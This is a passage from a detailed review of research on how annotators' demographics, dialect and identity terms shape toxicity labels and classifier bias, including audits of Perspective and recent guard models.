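In these experiments, the own-group advantage is small, and the same group's classifier usually does better whichever group's labels are used for testing. If the groups held strongly opposed standards and the classifiers had learned them, each classifier would outperform the other on its own group's labels. The small positive advantages in the personal-attack data could reflect some difference in standards, but they do not explain why training on one group's labels produced classifiers that did better on both groups' labels.

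Another possible explanation is that some groups' labels contain more random mistakes. Mistakes in the training labels would make a classifier worse on every test, and mistakes in the test labels would lower every classifier's score. Annotators who make more random mistakes should also agree less with one another. In the personal-attack data, only the age comparison fits this explanation. People over 30 agreed with one another more than younger people did (0.50 against 0.47), and their labels produced better classifiers. Native speakers agreed less than non-native speakers (0.46 against 0.50), yet their labels worked better. Agreement was almost the same at both education levels. Men agreed more than women (0.51 against 0.45), but their labels had no clear advantage.

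Lerner and colleagues' results do not consistently fit the noise explanation either. Their measure of disagreement within a group was 0.36 for annotators under 38 and 0.12 for older ones, and the younger group's labels were harder to predict, as that explanation implies. But non-White annotators had the lowest disagreement of any group, at 0.11 compared with 0.17 for White annotators, and every classifier predicted their labels less well than those of White annotators. The measure may understate disagreement in small groups, because a pair with only one label from a group cannot show any.

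Groups may also differ in how often they apply the label. Suppose native speakers call more comments attacks than non-native speakers do. A classifier trained on their labels has more positive examples to learn from, so it gives higher scores and catches more attacks at a fixed threshold, whichever group labeled the test set. The results of Al Kuwatly and her co-authors fit this pattern. Classifiers trained on labels from native speakers, and from people with less schooling, caught more attacks on every test set and wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless comments as the others. Harmless comments usually far outnumber attacks, so extra false alarms barely change that share.

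Label frequency can also distort the test scores, because F1 depends on how common the positive label is. A classifier that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments has an F1 of 0.71 if attacks make up 10% of the test set, and 0.80 if they make up 20%. A group that labels more comments as attacks can therefore look easier to predict, even when the classifier is no better at telling attacks from harmless comments.

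This cannot be the whole explanation, because some groups were still easier to predict than others after Lerner and colleagues removed much of the effect. They measured balanced accuracy, which does not depend on how common each answer is, and adjusted each classifier's threshold to the group they were testing it on. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by giving each classifier the same share of positive examples, or by comparing how well the classifiers rank comments, which does not require a threshold.

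### Labels from the group a comment is about

Gender and education may be the wrong characteristics to compare for ordinary Wikipedia comments, because group membership should matter more when a text is about the group. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of annotators in the United States: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool from neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. By design, a third of the comments mentioned Black people or African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

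The researchers trained one classifier per pool, labeling each comment with the share of the pool's annotators who found it toxic. They then measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
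| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, the source of the training texts | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ pool's classifier did best on two test sets and worst on the third. The correct answers in these tests were the datasets' original labels, which came from annotators who were not recruited by identity. Goyal and colleagues did not test the classifiers on the three pools' own labels, so their results cannot show whether the LGBTQ pool's classifier predicts LGBTQ people's judgements best.

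The classifiers did learn different things. One commenter supported the LGBT cause and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control pool's classifier gave this comment a score of 0.520 and the LGBTQ pool's gave it 0.115, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the control classifier would flag it. But the LGBTQ pool's classifier was not always more lenient towards supportive comments. Another commenter asked how gay people doing what is natural for them could show a failure to love God. The control classifier gave this comment 0.385 and the LGBTQ pool's gave it 0.733, although the writer seems to be defending gay people.

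The largest gaps were smaller with the African American pool. A comment that listed homicide figures by race scored 0.178 on the control classifier and 0.393 on the one trained on the African American pool's labels, both below a threshold of 0.5. These examples come from the comments on which the classifiers differed most. The researchers also trained only one classifier per pool, and even two classifiers trained on the same labels would differ somewhat.

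Labels from one minority group did not always improve how a classifier handled comments about another. Goyal and colleagues measured how reliably each classifier gave harmless comments that mention a group lower toxicity scores than toxic comments that do not. The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did better than the control classifier for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The one trained on the African American pool's labels did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". A developer who recruited a single "minority" pool could miss these differences.

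Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, extended the idea to eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. A language model wrote the dataset's 6,822 posts, and another model added comments before and after 4,302 of them to imitate a conversation. An *in-group annotator* belongs to the group that a text is about, and an *out-group annotator* does not. Three annotators of each kind rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group it targeted.

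In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts. Some of this difference could be chance, because labels from three people are unstable. If 30% of a single crowd would call a post toxic, a majority of three people from that crowd would do so about 22% of the time, and two such panels would disagree on about 34% of such posts. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the groups really differ, because chance would not favour one side. For most groups, out-group annotators more often saw harm where in-group annotators saw none, but for posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that in-group annotators reported.

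Suvarna and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, to predict the in-group labels. It reached 75.2% accuracy on 669 test posts. The best general-purpose model they compared it with, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 69.7%. Among dedicated moderation tools, Llama Guard 3 scored 68.7%, OpenAI's moderation service 63.6% and Perspective 58.6%. On posts with added context, the fine-tuned model scored 9 points higher than the best alternatives.

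Most of this gain did not depend on who supplied the labels. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on different labels from the dataset, they got the following accuracies, all measured against in-group labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Training on out-group labels produced 8.0 points of the 10.9-point gain in accuracy, perhaps because it taught the model what kind of posts to expect and where to draw the line between classes. In-group labels added another 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, and beat the majority label of both groups by two posts. With 669 test posts, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, so even the 2.9-point difference is uncertain.

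Suvarna and her co-authors treat in-group labels as the gold standard, so they report no accuracy against out-group labels, and we cannot work out the own-group advantage without it. The wording of the question may also matter, because out-group annotators had to guess how other people would react, whereas in-group annotators could draw on their own reactions. If in-group labels do train better classifiers, it may be because they contain fewer wrong guesses, not because the two groups have different values.

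### How much demographic groups explain

Critics of demographic comparisons argue that a person's age or gender does little to predict how that person will label a comment. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps to predict individual judgements, using 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 people from the 2021 study that supplied the "holy shit, you are perfect!" comment.

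The basic model has a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version adds a layer for each demographic group, which all its members share. A third version has the same extra layers but assigns people to groups at random. If demographics carry useful information, the version with real groups should perform better than the one with random groups.

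It did not do so significantly for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women's labels, for example, the F1 scores were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. Balayn's team had similarly found that adding age, gender and education barely changed overall accuracy on the Wikipedia data.

The random groups are a useful control that other studies lack. When Lerner and colleagues combined their group classifiers by majority vote, accuracy improved for eight of nine demographic groups compared with a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. They suggest that giving each group equal weight may have reduced the imbalance in the data. But combining several classifiers often improves accuracy no matter how the data are divided, so a fair test would also combine classifiers trained on random groups.

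Orlikowski and colleagues caution that their models had already learned from about 17 labels per annotator on average, and that those labels may contain most of the information a demographic category could add. They also tested one characteristic at a time and used a broad definition of toxicity. They expect group layers to help more when the texts mention the groups in question.

Before the work starts, a developer choosing a pool has no labels from the applicants and needs to predict how the pool as a whole will label the comments, rather than each person's judgements. Group membership can explain very little about individuals and still have a large effect on the pool's labels. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would flag a comment, and the groups are equally large. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variation in individual judgements, but a majority of eleven people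 from A would flag the comment about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for eleven people from B.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked how much of the disagreement on a comment any grouping of its annotators could explain. They call a comment polarised if its ratings form more than one peak. Their measure is 0 for a single peak and approaches 1 as a second peak becomes as high as the first. For each comment, they searched for the least polarised set of three or more annotators. They call any polarisation left in that set *inherent polarisation*, which no known or hidden grouping of the comment's annotators can explain.

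They found inherent polarisation in two datasets with about five annotators per comment, but none in two datasets with 70 or more. This is partly due to arithmetic. Any three people who gave the same rating form a set with no polarisation. With five possible ratings, eleven annotators must include three who agree, so the measure has to be zero for any panel of eleven or more. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no three of their ratings form a single peak. The result shows that five labels are often too few to trace the disagreement on a comment to any group, not that the disagreement is unrelated to groups.

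Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for group effects by comparing polarisation within real groups to polarisation within random groups of the same size. In the four datasets, gender and race consistently accounted for some of the polarisation. Differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators. The direction of polarisation can also differ between comments. Women might rate one comment as more toxic than men do, and men might rate the next one higher, so averaging over the whole dataset would hide both differences.

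### Small averages and contested comments

Goyal and colleagues recruited an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool and a control pool of annotators. Over all the comments, the control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 30% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 29% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was even smaller and not statistically significant. Yet on about 12% of comments, the control pool's average rating differed from that of each of the other pools by at least one point on a four-point scale. The control pool's rating was the higher one about as often as it was the lower one, so these differences mostly cancelled out. Two classifiers, each trained on a different pool's ratings, could therefore flag nearly the same share of comments overall but remove different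 ones.

Some of the large gaps, however, must be chance. If a crowd is evenly split on a comment between "toxic" and "not toxic", which are two points apart on the scale, the average ratings of two panels of five from that crowd will differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Among 5,000 such comments, we would expect about ten where everyone on one panel says "toxic" and everyone on the other says "not toxic". The most striking examples in the study are splits like these, where all five control annotators said "toxic" and none of the African American annotators did. To measure how many large gaps come from identity, the researchers would have needed a second control panel.

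Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned identities, compared with about 49% of those where two pools gave the same average rating. The 71% is only weak evidence that disagreement concentrates on comments about identity, because two thirds of the sample mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people by design. The clearer finding is that comments without identity terms produce less disagreement. Raters within each pool may also disagree more about comments on race and sexuality, which would widen the gaps that arise between panels by chance.

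A classifier may not learn how groups differ, even when they disagree about contested comments. When Lerner and colleagues trained classifiers only on the 1,500 pairs they had selected for disagreement, accuracy was close to chance, although each pair had at least ten labels. The classifiers learned something useful only after the researchers added pairs on which people agreed more. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that researchers need up to 20 annotators per comment to attribute polarisation to groups reliably, about four times as many as Goyal and colleagues had in each pool.

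## Studies of dialect and identity terms in labelled datasets

Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless posts in *African American English* (AAE), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, with its own grammar and vocabulary. They also flag harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they contain an *identity term*, a word that names a social group. These are the two best-known cases of over-flagging, and they can have different causes. An annotator who doesn't know AAE may label a friendly post offensive, and the classifier then learns the mistake. A classifier may wrongly flag sentences containing "gay" even when every label in its training data is correct, because of which texts the dataset contains.

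Most of the evidence comes from existing datasets that differ in annotators, instructions and texts at once, so researchers can rarely trace a skew to one source.

### AAE in the training labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One, from 2017, contains about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other, from 2018, contains about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, then compared these estimates with the labels. The estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with "offensive" in the first dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second (0 is no relationship, 1 a perfect one). Their correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at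 −0.06 and 0.14.

No single word explains most of these correlations. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlations. Almost all of them remained. The exception was the correlation for the "hateful" label in the 2018 dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", a form that many AAE speakers use in a friendly way.

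The team then trained a classifier on each dataset. The table shows how often the classifiers gave tweets a label that the annotators had not given them. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose vocabulary the statistical model associates with mostly white neighbourhoods.

| Dataset and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017, neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
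| 2018, abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018, none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers wrongly flagged AAE tweets far more often than White-aligned ones, and wrongly passed White-aligned tweets far more often than AAE ones. This isn't visible in overall accuracy, which on the 2017 dataset was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for White-aligned ones (87.5%). Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give a likely reason. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in their test portion of this dataset as toxic, so a classifier that flagged every AAE tweet would be right 97% of the time. Only 49 AAE tweets in that portion were labelled harmless, so false positive rates for AAE on this dataset are based on few tweets.

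Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets without toxicity labels. The average predicted probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for White-aligned ones. For "abusive" it was 24.6% and 11.4%. To interpret these gaps as bias, one must assume, as the researchers explicitly do, that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

### How researchers infer dialect

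Twitter accounts do not usually state their owners' race or dialect, so the statistical model infers dialect from the words in a tweet. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it in 2016 by matching tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from and learning which words go with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. The model estimates how much of a new tweet's language belongs to each of these four categories. Sap's team counted a tweet as AAE if the estimate for the Black category exceeded 80%.

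Tweets with high estimates show the spelling, grammar and vocabulary that linguists associate with African American English (AAE). But *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), which used the same model, lists several problems. Many African Americans don't use AAE, some people who use it aren't African American, and a high cut-off may miss people who switch between varieties. The model may also rely on words that annotators treat as abusive. If a swear word is more common in Black neighbourhoods, it raises both a tweet's AAE estimate and its toxicity score, which widens the measured gap.

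Using self-reported race avoids this circularity. Sap's team had tweets from 4,132 survey participants, including 374 African Americans. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for those by white participants. The ratio is 1.5, compared with 2.1 for inferred dialect. The gap is therefore not just a product of the dialect model. However, the two ratios measure different things, because not all tweets by African Americans are in AAE.

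### Five datasets with different annotators

Davidson and his co-authors trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter datasets. They compared the classifiers' predictions for 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in White-aligned English. The last two columns of the table restrict the comparison to tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word or the word "bitch".

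| Dataset and annotators | Label | AAE users | White-aligned users | Ratio | Ratio with n-word | Ratio with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2016, activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2017, US crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2017, US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
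| 2017, researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2018, crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 2018, crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The skew appeared with every kind of annotator, including feminist and anti-racism activists and a group of crowdworkers, 48% of whom lived in Venezuela. The main exception was the racism label, which two of the classifiers gave to very few tweets and one gave more often to tweets by White-aligned users.

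These very different people may have misread AAE in the same way. But the datasets' builders also all used keywords to find at least some of the tweets. If a keyword is common in AAE, searching for it collects many AAE tweets that contain swearing or slurs and few ordinary AAE tweets. Davidson and colleagues say this happened in the 2017 crowdworker dataset.

The classifier trained on the 2017 crowdworker labels flagged 22.2% of AAE users' tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of White-aligned users' tweets, a gap of 13.8 points. The two words in the table account for roughly a quarter of that gap. The classifier flagged practically every tweet containing either word, and such tweets make up at most about 4% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.7% of the White-aligned users' tweets. Other offensive words may explain some of the rest, as may harmless features of AAE that the classifier has learned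 to associate with abuse.

### Telling annotators about dialect

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators rate AAE tweets differently when they know the dialect. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. In the first condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet. In the second, 143 also saw its inferred dialect, and in the third, 81 also saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

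| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to say a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race made them significantly less likely to say it offended them personally.

The experiment changed more than what annotators knew about the author. The researchers also told the second and third groups that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Some annotators may have followed this hint, and others, as the researchers suggest, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

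Between 72% and 77% of the workers in each group were white, so the labels changed without a large change in the pool's racial mix. This is good evidence that instructions affect how annotators label AAE. It does not show that the new labels were more accurate, because the study had no reference judgements from AAE speakers. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels.

### Annotators' beliefs and race

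In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which annotators find AAE offensive. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts, five of them in AAE and free of vulgar words. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE, which could contain vulgar words. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post in the second study. Participants also completed questionnaires about their beliefs, including a scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

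In the first study, people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Their ratings of offensiveness did not differ significantly. In the second study, conservatives and people with traditional values rated AAE posts as significantly more offensive. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings of AAE posts was just short of statistical significance.

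Beliefs mattered much more for posts that attacked Black people. In the first study, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). A pool with many such annotators would therefore miss anti-Black abuse, and might also slightly over-flag AAE.

White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. The difference in the first study was 0.14 standard deviations, but only about 83 participants were Black, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The correlation of 0.089 for racist beliefs is equivalent to a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which is only slightly larger than the 0.14 difference by race. The study therefore gives little reason to think that beliefs matter for AAE and race does not.

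Even so, a developer can't assume that balancing the annotator pool by race will remove the bias against AAE. If Black and white annotators are equally likely to flag an AAE post, changing their shares of the pool doesn't change the post's expected label. Black annotators don't all use AAE or share one view of it, and some people who aren't Black know it well. Recruiting people who understand the dialect, or explaining it in the instructions, addresses the suspected mistake more directly. Racial balance may still help with anti-Black posts, which Black annotators rated as somewhat more offensive than white annotators did.

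### Stereotypes in annotation and classification

Annotators' beliefs about a group may also affect how they label posts that mention it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for such effects in individual annotations, aggregated labels and classifier errors.

In a study of individual annotations, 857 American adults labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups, such as Muslims, women and liberals. They also rated a typical member of each group for warmth and competence on eight-point scales. For each additional point they gave a group for competence, annotators applied 3% more hate labels to posts about it, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Perceived warmth made no significant difference.

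To study aggregated labels, the researchers used 5,535 Gab posts from a dataset labelled by 18 trained annotators. They had no measure of these annotators' own stereotypes, so they measured how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence and warmth in *word embeddings*, numerical representations of words based on which words occur together. The earlier result was reversed, with posts about groups associated with competence less likely to have a majority label of hate. The researchers suggest that training had made the annotators more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users attacked those groups more often.

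Finally, they trained three types of classifier on the dataset, 100 times each. All three produced more false positives for groups that the embeddings associated with less competence or warmth. Missed hate speech followed no consistent pattern.

The first study measured people's stated stereotypes and the other two measured associations in text, so the results do not trace a single bias from annotators to a model. The reversal also makes it hard to argue that the adults' bias in the first study would cause the classifier errors in the third. Stereotypes in pretrained language models cannot fully explain the errors either, because one of the three classifiers used only weighted word counts. A simpler possibility is that posts about some groups were more often hateful, and the classifiers learned to treat those groups' names as signs of hate.

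### How "gay" becomes evidence of toxicity

This can happen even when every label is right. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the Wikipedia project. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, which came from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is

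P(toxic, given "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment with the word was thus about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. A classifier using only this word would minimise its training loss by giving any sentence that contained it a score of 0.58. The other words in "I am a gay man" should lower the score, but only if the training data include enough harmless sentences like it. Otherwise, the classifier is unlikely to learn to distinguish a statement about oneself from an insult. The sentence's length adds to the problem, because toxic comments also tend to be short.

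New annotators would not correct a lopsided sample like this one, because they would also label the insults toxic and the harmless statements harmless, leaving the probability at 0.58. With AAE, however, replacing annotators who misread the dialect would correct some labels, though not an unbalanced selection of tweets. Having AAE speakers relabel the same tweets would help to separate the effect of misreading the dialect from the effect of tweet selection.

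### Adding harmless examples

To measure the error, Dixon's team put 51 identity terms into sentence templates. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The *false positive equality difference* adds up how far each term's false positive rate is from the overall rate:

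FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPRₜ is the same share among harmless sentences that contain term t. If the classifier treats every term alike, the sum is zero.

To correct the imbalance, the researchers added harmless text containing the most affected terms until the share of toxic comments for each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments. They took 4,620 samples from Wikipedia articles and assumed that they were harmless. A check of 1,000 samples found that 99.5% were. As a control, they added the same number of random samples from articles. They trained each version ten times.

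| Measure | Original data | Random text added | Targeted text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The targeted text reduced the false positive difference by 29% with almost no loss on ordinary comments. Random text did not help, so the gain came from the choice of examples, not their number. The false positive difference adds up each term's distance from the overall rate, so with 51 terms it cannot exceed 51 for one classifier. The published figures are higher, presumably because they add up the ten training runs. If so, the average distance fell from about 14.5 percentage points per term to 10.4. Changing under 4% of the training data, without new annotators, removed a substantial part of the error but left most of it.

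The method needs a list of terms, so it can miss groups that nobody thought to include. Template sentences are also simpler than most real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) therefore introduced a test set of real online comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity. Another approach changes only the identity term in a sentence and compares the predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

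### Training against dialect cues

Adding harmless AAE tweets to a dataset would be harder, because someone first has to recognise them as harmless. Xia and colleagues left the labels and texts alone and tried to stop the classifier from using dialect. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict toxicity, and an *adversary* uses them to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the adversary learns to guess the dialect, and then the encoder and classifier learn to minimise

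α × (toxicity loss) + (1 − α) × (loss for the adversary's guess against 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a probability of 0.5, and so cannot tell the dialects apart. The researchers set α to 0.05. The table shows how often the system wrongly labelled AAE tweets offensive or abusive before and after this training. The larger test set consists of 20,000 AAE tweets that the researchers assumed to be harmless.

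| Training data | Test tweets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 dataset | AAE tweets from the dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 2018 dataset | 20,000 AAE tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 2017 dataset | AAE tweets from the dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 2017 dataset | 20,000 AAE tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped modestly on the 2018 dataset, though it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and failed on the 2017 one. Xia and her co-authors point out that the 2017 test portion had very few harmless AAE tweets, so its result is unreliable. But the error rate did not fall on the 20,000 tweets either. The method more likely failed because annotators had labelled nearly all AAE tweets in the 2017 dataset toxic, compared with 71% in the 2018 test portion. When dialect and toxicity overlap so closely, a classifier can hardly learn one without the other.

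The adversary could still detect some dialect after training, and removing more of it sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. The method also depends on the disputed dialect model, and it cannot correct wrong labels. If annotators called a harmless AAE tweet abusive, the toxicity loss still trains the classifier to reproduce that label.

### Newer models

Recent evidence on AAE is thin. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared scores from toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, for text in AAE and in Standard American English. On average, the AAE text scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". The second ratio may reflect only a small absolute difference, because a ratio can be large when both scores are tiny. Toxic-bert is built on BERT, a language model from 2018, so the result shows that the pattern persists in a tool people still use but doesn't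 show whether newer designs share it.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three recent guard models on English sentences from HateCheck. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech on the surface and included mentions of identity groups, reclaimed slurs, and replies that quote hate to condemn it. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swearing.

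| Guard model | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

An open toxicity classifier in the same test had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing. The guard models were much better at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones, but they still flagged between a quarter and three fifths of the harmless ones. These figures combine several kinds of sentence, so they do not show how often the models wrongly flag a plain mention of a group.

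Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech, which may explain some of the flags. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds such safety systems. Sabadin and colleagues did not test AAE separately, so their results do not show whether guard models also over-flag the dialect.

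## Audits of deployed toxicity classifiers and filters

Researchers built most of the classifiers described so far for particular studies, but Perspective has scored real comments for publishers for almost ten years. Anyone with access can send it a text and get a toxicity score, such as 0.83 for "holy shit, you are perfect!", but people outside Jigsaw cannot look up who labelled its training data. Outside auditors can therefore measure how Perspective treats different people's speech much better than they can explain it.

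### What a Perspective score measures

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. It grew out of the project in which crowdworkers labelled Wikipedia discussions, and Jigsaw also trained it on comments from other online communities. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Perspective is free, covers 18 languages and returns scores for six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026 because, it says, there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

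Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, however, the instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met either condition. An annotator who found "holy shit, you are perfect!" rude could call it toxic without believing that anyone would leave. These instructions would produce more toxic labels than the published definition, whoever the annotators were.

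The second condition also requires annotators to predict how other people will behave, which is difficult. Hartmann and his co-authors cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Some readers evidently stay for the content that drives others away, so an annotator's answer may depend on which readers they have in mind.

It is also easy to misread the scores. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in most real discussions. If a score s were a perfect probability in that balanced dataset, we could convert it for a site where a share π of comments is toxic:

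odds that the comment is toxic = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

For a score of 0.9 on a site where 10% of comments are toxic, this gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, an even chance that the comment is toxic. If only 3% of comments are toxic, the chance falls to about 22%. Perspective's scores are not perfect probabilities, but the calculation shows why a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of readers would object.

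### Comparing Perspective with a large sample of Americans

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They recruited 17,280 American crowdworkers, who each rated 20 comments, and every comment received five ratings. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic".

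By that standard, 37% of the comments that Perspective scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were toxic, as were 51% of those it scored above 0.9. This does not prove that Jigsaw's annotators were unusually strict, because the conversion above gives about the same result for a score of 0.9 on a site where 10% of comments are toxic. The researchers also counted comments with a median rating of "slightly toxic" as not toxic, and Jigsaw's annotators may have called many such comments toxic.

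The researchers read 100 comments that Perspective scored much higher than the participants did, and 82% of them contained profanity that participants didn't mind. Of 100 comments that Perspective scored much lower than the participants did, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, and 17% contained political messages that participants found toxic. An operator who raised the threshold to allow more profanity would miss even more of the attacks.

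Kumar and colleagues also estimated how each of the participants' traits affected their ratings, holding the others constant. LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic, so if other participants flagged 30% of comments, LGBTQ+ participants would flag about 41%. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. Members of racial or ethnic minorities had slightly higher odds (1.13 times), and women and men did not differ significantly. Goyal and colleagues found a much smaller gap between their LGBTQ and control pools, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.04, so the size of the gap depends on the comments and on how researchers recruit.

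### A separate threshold for each user

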